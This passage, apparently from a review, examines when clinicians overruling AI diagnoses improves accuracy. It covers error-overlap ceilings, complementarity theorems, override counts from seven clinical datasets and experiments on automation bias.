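Payne and colleagues extend Friedman's theorem to claim that a health system which keeps learning and keeps improving how people and AI work together "will outperform humans or AI alone". They support this claim of complementarity with argument and examples, not data. Both clinicians in the table satisfy Friedman's theorem, but only the one with 80 correct overrides meets the extended version's standard.

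Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, compared human–AI pairs with pairs of people and pairs of AIs, and counted complementarity only when the mixed pair beat both. They found that an AI less accurate than a person could still be a better partner for that person than another human. For a radiology department choosing between an AI and a second reader, comparing pairs is more useful than looking at the accuracy of either one alone.

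Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object to the better-of-the-two test because it gives only a yes or a no. A team passes whether it beats the AI by a tenth of a point or halves the AI's errors, and the result doesn't account for the time, training and monitoring that the gain required. The test is also purely relative. An unskilled person and a poor AI can pass it by being slightly less bad together than either is alone, while nobody can pass it with a perfect AI, even though accepting all its answers would be entirely reliable.

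Reporting *κ*, or simply *t* − *a*, answers the complaint about size but not the one about effort. In the original example the clinician adds 20 correct decisions per 1,000 cases. If each of the 250 disagreements took her three extra minutes, each additional correct decision would take about 38 minutes of her time. That might be worthwhile for cancer diagnosis but not for minor skin complaints. All these measures can also be calculated only once the ground truth is known, so a clinician cannot use them to decide whether to overrule the AI on the patient in front of her. Ferrario and colleagues would keep complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside others such as its accuracy in different groups of patients and its stability when the software changes.

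### The ceiling set by shared errors

The 95% maximum in the 1,000-case example is an instance of a general ceiling. When the clinician chooses between her own answer and the AI's, combined accuracy cannot exceed

1 − P(both wrong)

The ceiling depends on error overlap, which is how often the AI and the clinician are wrong on the same cases. The table keeps the AI's accuracy at 85% and the clinician's at 80%, and varies only the number of shared errors. The correlation is between the AI's errors and the clinician's, and 0 means they err independently.

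| Both wrong | Error correlation | Only the clinician right | Only the AI right | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.21 | 150 | 200 | 100% |
| 30 | 0 | 120 | 170 | 97% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 100 | 150 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.49 | 50 | 100 | 90% |
| 150 | 0.84 | 0 | 50 | 85% |

In the bottom row, the clinician makes every error the AI makes, so no way of choosing between their answers can beat the AI. Less overlap between their errors raises the ceiling on accuracy but also gives her more disagreements to judge, from 50 in the bottom row to 350 in the top. If she can't tell which answer is right, she gains nothing from the higher ceiling.

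Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, distinguish failures where the potential for complementarity never existed from failures where it existed but the person did not use it. They suggest telling them apart by comparing people's final decisions with a statistical combination of the independent human and AI answers. If the combination outperforms both the human and the AI alone but the final decisions do not, the problem is how people relied on the AI. They add that when overlap is very low, people may not find the advice useful because it differs too much from their own thinking.

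Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, measure the potential and how much of it a team realises. They imagine 25 decisions on which the AI makes 13 errors and the human 15, with five errors in common. The AI makes fewer errors, so the total potential is its 13 errors. The human gets eight of these right alone, so the team could fix them by choosing the human's answer. Hemmer and colleagues call these eight the inherent potential. The other five are the collaborative potential, which the team can realise only by reaching an answer that neither party reached alone.

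For instance, a patient might have a benign growth, while the radiologist suspects a malignant tumour and the AI finds no cancer. If the radiologist sees which part of the scan the AI relied on and combines that with the patient's history, she may reach the right diagnosis. The ceiling above does not apply to this kind of exchange. On a yes/no question, though, she could exceed the ceiling only by rejecting an answer that she and the AI had both given.

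In their example the team makes nine errors and realises four of the 13 possible improvements. It adopts three right answers from the human and finds three new ones, but gets two cases wrong that the AI would have got right. In the 1,000-case example the potential is 150, of which 100 is inherent, and the clinician realises a net 20. She corrects 80 of the 100 AI errors within her reach, so her net gain is limited mainly by the 60 right AI answers she overrules.

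Hemmer and colleagues trace the potential to two sources. With information asymmetry, one party knows something the other does not, as in the broken-leg case. With capability asymmetry, both have the same information but process it differently, as when a radiologist and an AI read the same scan. To test the first, they had an AI estimate house prices from a table of data, and people who saw its estimates could also see a photograph of the house. To test the second, they had people classify images with help from AI models whose abilities differed from theirs by varying amounts. Both asymmetries increased the inherent potential and the improvement that teams realised, and teams outperformed both the people and the AI working alone. Neither task was medical, and a photograph of a house may be easier to use than a vague impression of a patient.

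How much the errors of people and machines differ has to be measured. Steyvers and colleagues had 145 people sort noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens, and ran five image-recognition networks on the same 4,800 pictures. They used a statistical model to combine each pair's answers and estimate how strongly the pair's underlying judgements were correlated. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. This supports the idea that people and machines have different blind spots. But these correlations are for confidence in each possible label, so they cannot be compared with the error correlations in the table above.

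Even so, mixed pairs outperformed the others only when the person and the network were fairly close in accuracy. A correlation of zero would have allowed a larger gap, but still a limited one. Confidence also mattered. On the noisiest pictures, the combined answers were right 63.6% of the time when the model used only the two parties' answers, and 74.8% when it also used their confidence and corrected for the categories each tended to confuse. A clinician who overrules an AI has to do this weighing in her head, usually without a record of her own or the AI's typical mistakes.

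### A proposed threshold for error correlation

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, consider rules that combine two parties' answers using each party's confidence. They claim that such a rule can outperform both parties if and only if the correlation between the parties' errors is below a threshold, which they put at 0.8 when each party is 80% accurate. They also give a formula for the best accuracy the team can reach.

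The formula fails a simple test. In their model, each party receives a noisy signal about whether the answer is yes or no. Sensitivity, *d*, is the distance between the average "yes" signal and the average "no" signal, measured in standard deviations. A party that draws the line midway between them and is right 80% of the time has a *d* of about 1.68. If two such parties make independent errors, the formula for the team's best accuracy reduces to

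0.80 + 0.20 × Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here Φ(*d*/√2) is about 0.883, which makes the team 97.7% accurate. But two independent parties who are each wrong 20% of the time are both wrong on 4% of cases. The rule that Guo and colleagues call optimal picks one of the two answers, so it cannot exceed 96%.

Even 96% would require the team to pick the right side in every disagreement. When yes and no are equally common, standard signal detection theory puts the best possible accuracy from two such independent signals at about 88%. The formula also overestimates accuracy for two people who answer by tossing coins. In that case *d* is zero and the formula gives a team accuracy of 75%, but no rule can do better than 50%.

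The threshold has similar problems. At 80% accuracy, the general equation gives a threshold of 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. Guo and colleagues note that the equation is exact only for parties whose accuracy is close to chance, but they still apply the shortcut, which sets the threshold equal to accuracy, to parties who are 80% accurate and to a pair of radiologists who are 75% accurate. They also write that near-perfect parties need a correlation near zero, but the shortcut would allow them a correlation near 1.

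They report a close match between predicted and observed accuracy on two image-classification datasets, including a correlation of 0.94 on the photographs that Steyvers and colleagues used. But the formula gives impossible results in the simplest case, and a good fit on these datasets doesn't fix that. A hospital should not use the threshold to choose an AI. It can instead calculate the ceiling directly by counting the cases that both the clinician and the AI get wrong.

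### Why performance has to vary across cases

A high ceiling helps only if the clinician relies on her own judgment in the right cases. To show what this requires, Donahue and colleagues divide cases into types, within which the human and the algorithm each have a fixed average error. The combined error for each type is a weighted average of these two errors, with the human's error weighted by how closely the final decision follows the human.

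Their results rule out complementarity in three situations. The first is when each party's error rate is the same for every type of case, because the type then gives no reason to rely on one party more for some cases than for others. The second is when one party is at least as good as the other on every type, because the team would do best to follow that party throughout. The third is when the final decision gives the human the same weight on every type. The covariance is then zero, so *κ* is zero too, and the team's accuracy is a weighted average of the two parties' accuracies, which cannot exceed the higher one.

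They illustrate the conditions with doctors who grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. Alone, the doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.50. Half the patients are of type 1 and half of type 2. Each pair of numbers in the table gives type 1 first. The covariance is between the weight on the doctor and her advantage over the algorithm.

| Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Weight on doctor | Covariance | Combined error |
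|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.10 | −0.16 | 0.79 |
| 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 1.15 / 0.35 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.175 | 0.45 |

The average weight on the doctor is one half in every row, and the algorithm is better by 0.25 grades overall, so the covariance must exceed 0.125 for the team to beat the algorithm. In the top row, the doctor trusts herself on exactly the patients she judges badly, and the team does worse than either party alone. In the middle row, she makes the opposite choices, and the team improves but still doesn't beat the algorithm. In the bottom row, she relies on the algorithm just as she does in the middle row, but the team beats both the doctor and the algorithm because their strengths differ more between the two types of patient.

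A clinician can add to the accuracy of an AI that struggles with the same kind of case as she does, provided that her relative advantage changes enough from one kind to another. Donahue and colleagues give another example in which both do worse on type 1, as they might on blurred images. The doctor is off by 1.48 grades on type 1 and 0.02 on type 2, and the algorithm is off by 0.53 and 0.47. With the weights of the bottom row, the combined error is again 0.45.

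Donahue and colleagues prove that complementarity in this model always makes diagnosis worse for some type of case than it would be with the doctor alone. In the bottom row, the error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 grades with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the algorithm's help. If the algorithm's help reduced the error on every type, the algorithm alone would have to be better than the doctor on every type, and then the team could not beat it. When the types correspond to groups of patients, say by sex or ethnicity, a hospital could raise its overall accuracy while making diagnosis worse for one of them. The proof assumes that the combined error on each type lies between the doctor's and the algorithm's, so it might not apply to a team that reaches new answers through discussion.

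### Counting shared information twice

A clinician can give her own judgment the right weight only if she knows how much of what the AI tells her is new. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when she doesn't know this. In its model, the human and the AI each draw on part of a common pool of clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. The effect of seeing the AI's advice is the value of the new information minus a penalty for using it badly.

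They analyse correlation neglect, the mistake of treating the AI's view as independent evidence even though it rests partly on evidence the person has already considered. They cite research suggesting that radiologists do this.

They give an example that shows how much independence matters. A disease affects 0.1% of patients. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of those who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who do not. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. But if the AI flags a patient solely because of a test result that the doctor has already taken into account, its flag adds nothing and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treats the two flags as independent will believe it is 83.1%.

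The same mistake can make an accurate AI harmful. Suppose a doctor estimates a quantity by averaging eight equally reliable clues. If the expected squared error of a single clue is 1, the error of her estimate is 0.125. An AI gives her the average of four clues, and she combines the two averages as if they shared no clues. If all four are new to her, her error falls to 0.083. If two are new, it falls to 0.111. If only one is new, its benefit is cancelled by the harm from counting the other three twice, and the error stays at 0.125. If none is new, the error rises to 0.139, which is worse than without the AI.

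The equations of Amin and colleagues imply that advice can do such harm only when the human already has more than half of the AI's clues. They find three patterns as AI improves:

- With low overlap, the human benefits from the AI from the start, and the two together beat either alone until the AI becomes so good that it does better by itself.
- With intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes the human worse, a better one produces complementarity, and a still better one should decide alone.
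- With high overlap, the human with the AI is never the best option. The human should decide alone while the AI is weak, and the AI should decide alone once it is strong.

In this model, seeing the AI's advice would never make people's decisions worse if they could allow for the overlap perfectly. So when advice does harm, the harm comes from how people use the information. Such harm would be an exception even to Friedman's modest theorem. The conclusion that AI should eventually decide alone also assumes that people do not get better at using the information.

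Amin and colleagues argue that if an AI becomes more capable by learning more from the same records and images, the proportion of its information that the clinician already has will stay roughly constant. This overlap changes when the AI gets a new source of data or the clinician directs her attention differently. A doctor who examines the patient and asks about symptoms missing from the chart contributes more than one who rereads laboratory results the AI has already processed.

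The model covers numerical estimates, not decisions to accept or overrule an answer, so it does not give a value for *κ*. It does suggest one reason why *κ* may be low. A clinician who mistakes a repetition of her own evidence for confirmation has less reason to question a wrong answer, so overrides will be missing in cases where patients need them.

### Why confidence alone cannot guarantee a gain

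Even if the clinician and the AI both know how reliable their own judgements are, the clinician cannot in general solve the problem by following whichever of them is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this. The paper assumes that both parties are calibrated, which means that among the patients to whom a party gives a 70% probability of disease, 70% have it. It considers every fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them or following the more confident party.

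A rule for combining the clinician's and the AI's judgments should at least never do worse, in any setting, than the less accurate of the two. The theorem shows that any rule meeting this minimal requirement must nearly always follow the same party. Any rule that genuinely combines the two will therefore do worse than both in some settings.

Calibration describes each party's predictions as a whole, but the clinician needs to know about the cases where they disagree. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 patients a 95% probability of disease, and 950 of them have it. The clinician thinks 50 of the 1,000 are healthy. She should overrule the AI on all 50 if they are the healthy patients, and on none if they are all sick. The AI is perfectly calibrated either way, and the clinician can be too, depending on how her other patients turn out.

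The theorem allows one exception, which is that it is safe to follow a calibrated party who is completely certain, whatever the other predicts, because that party is always right. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party normally decide and the other step in only to correct obvious mistakes, which is close to Meehl's advice about broken legs. High confidence is not enough for the guarantee, since a clinician who is 95% sure may still be wrong in most of the cases where the AI disagrees with her.

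This result concerns guarantees and does not show that overrides usually do harm. A particular clinician may beat a particular AI year after year, but nobody can infer that she will from her confidence and the AI's, even if both report it honestly. According to Peng and colleagues, methods that combine predictions successfully rely either on independent errors, which a hospital cannot ensure between a clinician and an AI, or on data that record both parties' predictions and the true outcome for the same cases.

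## Measuring overrides in seven clinical datasets

To measure the effect of overrides, a study has to record four things for each case: the clinician's answer before seeing the AI's, the AI's answer, the final decision and the ground truth. Each of the first three can be right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, by Andrea Campagner, Federico Cabitza and Vincenzo Crupi, analyses seven clinical datasets. The table counts the patterns in one of them, a study of knee MRI scans in which radiologists classified each scan as normal or abnormal, saw the AI's answer, and then kept or changed their own.

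| First answer | AI's answer | Final decision | What the radiologist did | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Accepted a right answer | 947 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Overruled a right answer she had shared | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Overruled the AI and was right | 202 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Gave up her right answer for the AI's wrong one | 21 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Switched to the AI's right answer | 46 |
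| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Overruled the AI and was wrong | 238 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Overruled a wrong answer she had shared | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Accepted a wrong answer | 82 |

Without the first answers, we couldn't separate the 21 readings in which the AI misled a radiologist from the 82 in which she would have been wrong anyway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2012 review that proposes measuring automation bias by counting cases like those 21. Even with the first answers, we can learn little about reliance from the 947 readings in the top row. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that a clinician whose first answer matches the AI's may have relied on it or kept her own view.

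If the clinician sees the AI's answer first, researchers can still measure *r*, *q* and the net gain, *t* − *a*, but not *κ*, because they never observe *h*. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists in the MRI study read some scans in this order and reached 84% accuracy with an AI that was 80% accurate, a net gain of four points.

### The knee MRI data in full

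The radiologists' first answers were right in 1,181 of 1,548 readings (76.3%), the AI's answers in 1,242 (80.2%) and the final decisions in 1,196 (77.3%). If every final answer that differs from the AI's counts as an override, the radiologists made 203 correct overrides and 249 wrong ones, for an override rate of 29.2% and an override precision of 44.9%. The final decisions therefore included 46 fewer right answers than the AI's, a difference of 3.0 percentage points.

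The average of *a* and *h*, weighted by the override rate, is 79.1%, so *κ* is −1.8 points. Randomly assigning 29.2% of the scans to the radiologists would have produced more accurate decisions than letting them choose when to overrule the AI.

Their choices were close to random. Their first answer differed from the AI's in 507 readings, and that answer was right in 223 (44%). They kept their own answer in 440 of the 507 and were right in 46% of those.

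### Conditions for complementarity

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi define three conditions:

- **Human Correction:** when the final decision follows the clinician against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right.
- **Algorithmic Correction:** when the clinician switches to the AI's answer, the AI is right more often than wrong.
- **Agreement:** the clinician never changes an answer that the AI shares.

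They prove that if Agreement holds, the team beats both the clinician and the AI exactly when Algorithmic Correction and Human Correction both hold. The MRI data satisfy Algorithmic Correction, by 46 readings to 21, but fail Human Correction, by 202 to 238.

Their Theorem 4 covers clinicians who sometimes abandon an answer that the AI shares. It requires each kind of correction to succeed by a margin larger than a penalty, which is the number of right shared answers the clinicians abandon minus the number of wrong ones. In a dataset of spinal X-rays, orthopaedists abandoned 16 right shared answers and 10 wrong ones, so the penalty was six. Human Correction succeeded in 45 readings and failed in 9, and Algorithmic Correction succeeded in 38 and failed in 5, so the margins of 36 and 33 were well above the penalty.

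These theorems are useful for organizing the results, but they do not explain why a team succeeds. The two inequalities in Theorem 4 are *t* > *a* and *t* > *h* with the terms rearranged. Human Correction is the one-half rule for overrides applied to cases where the clinician and the AI initially disagreed. The paper describes some of its datasets as empirical validation of the theorems, but no dataset could have contradicted them.

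### Results for all seven datasets

The same calculation gives these results for the other datasets. Accuracies and rates are percentages, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

| Dataset | *h* | *a* | *t* | *r* | *q* | *t* − *a* | *κ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76.3 | 80.2 | 77.3 | 29.2 | 45 | −3.0 | −1.8 |
| ECG | 59.3 | 70.0 | 66.4 | 20.7 | 41 | −3.6 | −1.4 |
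| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73.0 | 83.5 | 77.9 | 21.7 | 37 | −5.6 | −3.3 |
| Endoscopy: inflammatory lesions | 77.7 | 80.8 | 80.3 | 15.6 | 48 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Endoscopy: colitis scoring | 82.6 | 80.0 | 84.2 | 20.9 | 60 | +4.3 | +3.7 |
| Spinal X-rays | 78.8 | 77.8 | 88.2 | 27.8 | 69 | +10.4 | +10.1 |
| Colorectal lesions | 76.9 | 72.9 | 80.2 | 15.3 | 74 | +7.3 | +6.7 |

All seven datasets show augmentation, since final decisions were 1.0 to 9.4 points more accurate than the clinicians' first answers. Only the bottom three show complementarity. In the other four, clinicians would have made fewer errors by accepting every AI answer.

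Estimates of override precision may be too high for tasks with more than two possible answers, because the published counts record only whether each answer was right. The ECG readers typed their diagnoses as free text, so some of the 168 readings in which all three answers were wrong may be overrides that replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. If all of them were, precision would be 21% instead of 41%, but the net loss would still be 3.6 points.

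### Checking the counts against the original studies

Several totals do not match the numbers of readers and cases that the paper gives. The original studies explain most of the differences:

| Dataset | Readers × cases in the paper | Readings counted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 12 × 120 = 1,440 | 1,548 | None found; a later report has 14 radiologists, which would give 1,680 |
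| ECG | 21 × 20 = 420 | 840 | Readers could revise twice, after the AI's answer and after its explanation |
| Endoscopy, each task | 274 × 30 = 8,220 | 5,149, 4,480 and 4,336 | Many participants stopped early |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 × 12 = 84 | 288 | The counts fit a larger study with 16 readers and 18 images |
| Colorectal lesions | 21 × 504 = 10,584 | 10,580 | Four readings are missing |

In the original MRI experiment, reported in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), radiologists who answered first and then saw only the AI's answer reached 84% to 85% accuracy. When they also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the AI, the less specialised radiologists reached 73% and the more specialised ones 80%. The 77% in the seven-dataset analysis falls between the two heat-map results, so the explanations the radiologists saw may partly explain their poor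 overrides.

Researchers simulated the AI in five of the datasets and used real systems only in the X-ray and colorectal studies. They set the simulated AI's accuracy at 80% for the MRI scans and 70% for the ECGs, and made its first five ECG answers correct so that early mistakes would not discourage readers from using it. Researchers who simulate an AI also choose which cases it gets wrong, so the experiment's design partly determines how much the AI's errors overlap with clinicians' errors, and therefore how many AI errors the clinicians could correct.

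The colorectal study used a real AI but a different procedure. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions from video clips, first without the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it. They therefore read each clip afresh instead of confirming or revising an answer they had just given. Some of the changes between sessions may reflect ordinary inconsistency or practice, and the study had no group that read the clips twice without the AI's diagnosis.

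The AI's accuracy in this study is 72.9%, or 84.9% without the roughly 1,500 readings in which the endoscopists found its output uncertain or did not notice it. If an endoscopist diagnosed one of those readings correctly, it appears in the table as a correct override, although there was no clear AI answer to overrule.

This could change the result. The AI gave a clear but wrong answer in roughly 1,370 readings, and the endoscopists overruled 424 of its right answers. To improve on its clear answers, they would have had to correct more than 424 of those errors, or about 31%. The eight counts do not show whether the endoscopists did this, because the counts combine the clear errors with the uncertain outputs.

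### The "dominance trap"

The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in all four datasets without complementarity, and slightly less accurate than them in the three with it. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi interpret this as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting its errors. If they are right, a hospital that buys a better AI could lose some of the benefit of having clinicians check it.

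If a strong AI made clinicians too deferential, they would often have given up right answers when the AI was wrong. The table uses the eight patterns to show how often they kept those answers, and how often they switched when the AI was right and they were wrong.

| Dataset | AI's lead over clinicians (points) | Kept a right answer against a wrong AI | Switched from a wrong answer to a right AI |
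|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | +3.9 | 91% | 16% |
| ECG | +10.7 | 86% | 41% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | +10.5 | 85% | 37% |
| Endoscopy: inflammatory lesions | +3.1 | 85% | 34% |
| Endoscopy: colitis scoring | −2.7 | 78% | 34% |
| Spinal X-rays | −1.0 | 90% | 81% |
| Colorectal lesions | −3.9 | 64% | 77% |

Clinicians in the first four datasets kept at least 85% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, a higher share than in the colitis and colorectal datasets, where teams achieved complementarity. But they also kept most of their wrong answers, which was their main problem. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed several of these studies and found a strong self-anchoring bias among the MRI radiologists: they stuck to wrong first answers when the AI was right. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues,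 2026) also found, in a separate experiment, that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight.

Much of the link between the AI's lead in accuracy and the failure of Human Correction can be explained without such a trap. The less accurate party is wrong in most yes/no disagreements, so a clinician less accurate than the AI will tend to fail the condition even if the AI's strength hasn't affected her confidence. For example, clinicians responded to the AI in similar ways in two of the endoscopy tasks, finding inflammatory lesions and scoring colitis. But they had been right in 43% of their disagreements with the AI on lesions, where overrides lowered accuracy, and in 55% on colitis, where overrides raised it.

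The AI-first readings are also evidence against the trap. *Five Degrees of Separation* reports that, with the same simulated AIs, readers who saw the AI's answer from the start scored 84% on the MRI scans and 82% on the ECGs, above the AI's own 80% and 70%. If a strong AI were enough to stop readers from correcting it, these readers should have failed to correct it too.

Seven datasets would be weak evidence for the trap in any case. The three endoscopy tasks come from one study with overlapping participants. In the X-ray dataset, the orthopaedists beat the AI by three readings out of 288. The loss in the inflammatory-lesion task comes from 339 correct and 360 wrong overrides, a difference that chance could easily produce. A better test would give the same clinicians AIs of different accuracy on comparable cases. It would also have to run for months, because clinicians may start deferring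 to an AI only after long experience of it being usually right.

### Limits of the measurements

The number of readings makes these datasets look larger than they are. In the X-ray data, the AI was wrong in 64 readings, but these came from 16 readers looking at the same four images. All 55 correct overrides come from those four images. Adding a hundred readers would make the estimate for those images more precise, but would not show how orthopaedists would handle the AI's mistakes on other images. Readings by the same clinician are also correlated, since a radiologist who distrusts the AI will overrule it repeatedly. Reverberi and colleagues accounted for both problems with a statistical model in which endoscopists differ in skill and lesions differ in difficulty.

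A hospital may learn the true diagnosis for only some of its overrides, and these may be a misleading sample. Suppose clinicians overrule an AI on 100 suspected cancers. They change "normal" to "abnormal" 60 times and are right 20 times, and they change "abnormal" to "normal" 40 times and are right 36 times. Override precision is therefore 56%. But if only patients with an abnormal final result have a biopsy, the hospital will learn the diagnosis for only the first 60 overrides and calculate a precision of 33%.

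In the same example, accuracy hides which kinds of errors the overrides fix, because it counts a missed cancer and a false alarm alike. The 100 overrides produce 12 more correct decisions than the AI alone, because clinicians find 16 more cancers but raise four more false alarms. Overrides that missed four more cancers and avoided 16 false alarms would have the same effect on accuracy, though few patients would consider them equally good. A hospital can avoid this problem by reporting overrides in each direction separately.

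In the colorectal study, the AI's help raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 61% among less experienced endoscopists but only 15% among experts. The experts were more willing to accept the AI's false alarms about adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. With the AI, they detected more adenomas but did not get better at recognising harmless lesions. Reverberi and colleagues consider it prudent to accept such false alarms in colonoscopy, but doing so lowers the experts' measured accuracy.

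### A hospital's own audit

Results from other hospitals' clinicians and simulated AIs are a poor guide to what will happen with a particular product. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose that each hospital measure error overlap on its own cases before adopting a large language model. Clinicians would record a diagnosis and plan without the model, the hospital would run a fixed version of the model on the same information, and reviewers would score both against an agreed standard.

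In Amoei and colleagues' example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong in about seven cases. The actual number is 2.1 times that, well above the suggested limit of 1.2. Amoei and colleagues also want a stricter limit for errors that could cause serious harm. If such harm is possible in about 1% of cases, a hospital needs around 1,000 cases to expect even ten where it is possible.

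The main difficulty is the number of cases an audit needs. A hospital cannot be confident that overlap is below the limit unless the whole margin of error is below it. Amoei and colleagues calculate that, at the error rates in their example, a clinician and a model whose errors are independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts determine the correct answer for that many cases, and the proposal calls for a new audit after every major change to the model.

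Low overlap in errors does not guarantee good overrides either. Shared errors were about 1.1 times as common as independence would predict for knee MRI, 1.0 times for spinal X-rays, and between about 1.6 and 2.4 times for the other five datasets. Yet the MRI radiologists did worse than the AI, while the endoscopists diagnosing colorectal lesions, where the ratio was 2.1, did better than their AI's recorded accuracy. An audit of unaided answers can measure only the errors that clinicians and the model could correct for each other, so Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians using the model.

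## How clinicians decide when to overrule

Clinicians working with an AI lose accuracy when they accept its wrong answers and when they overrule its right ones. In the formula *t* − *a* = (1 − *a*)*s* − *af*, the first failure lowers *s*, the share of AI errors that clinicians overrule, and the second raises *f*, the share of right answers that they overrule. A clinician who trusts the AI more will lower both *s* and *f*, overruling fewer right answers but accepting more wrong ones.

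### Accepting wrong answers

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues studied the first failure in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

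Three reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, and the difference after adjustment was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The flawed-advice group received errors in only three of the six cases, so the effect on those cases was probably larger. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the 14-point gap in first-choice diagnoses becomes about 29 points on the cases with errors.

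Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that this is the ordinary effect of bad information. The study's design allows that reading, because the comparison group had good advice and no group worked without AI. Some of the gap between the groups could therefore come from good advice helping physicians find diagnoses they would have missed alone, rather than from bad advice misleading them. The researchers would have needed the physicians' unaided answers to count cases of automation bias, and a third group given the same errors by a colleague or a textbook to show that AI advice is especially persuasive. The reply matters for choosing a remedy, but wrong acceptances lower *t* just as much even if doctors would have believed a colleague equally readily.

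The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions from a simulated AI. In a single session, the first ten suggestions were correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

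These rates are enough to calculate *s* and *f*. The table applies them to the 40 mammograms, on which the AI was 70% accurate, and counts only errors that readers replaced with the right rating.

| Readers | AI errors corrected (*s*) | Right answers overruled (*f*) | Ratio *s*/*f* | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 1.0 | 61.7% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 1.3 | 64.4% |
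| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 2.6 | 71.3% |

With a 70% accurate AI, overrides help only if readers are more than 2.3 times as likely to correct a wrong suggestion as to reject a right one. Only the very experienced readers exceeded this ratio. They rejected right suggestions nearly as often as the beginners did, so almost all of their advantage came from catching more errors. The beginners were as likely to reject a right suggestion as to correct a wrong one. A real product may be wrong less often than this simulated one, which would make readers less likely to expect errors and raise the ratio they need.

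#### When the evidence contradicts the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments, with 223 physicians recruited online, that tested whether clinicians catch an AI's errors once they see what happens to their patients. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision to give or withhold the drug, the physician saw whether the patient recovered.

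In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether they were labeled "highly sensitive" or "less sensitive". The 105 physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the "less sensitive" ones. On average, each physician withheld it from about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients, which led to between six and seven fewer recoveries. The physicians rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, averaging 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both.

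In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness for these groups at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively, when the correct rating was zero. In both experiments, the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have mistaken that recovery rate for the drug's effect without considering how many patients would have recovered anyway.

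Following the label also made the error harder to discover, because a physician who treats 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients leaves only about three untreated for comparison. The same problem arises on a ward where doctors nearly always follow an AI's treatment advice, since they rarely see how patients fare on the alternative.

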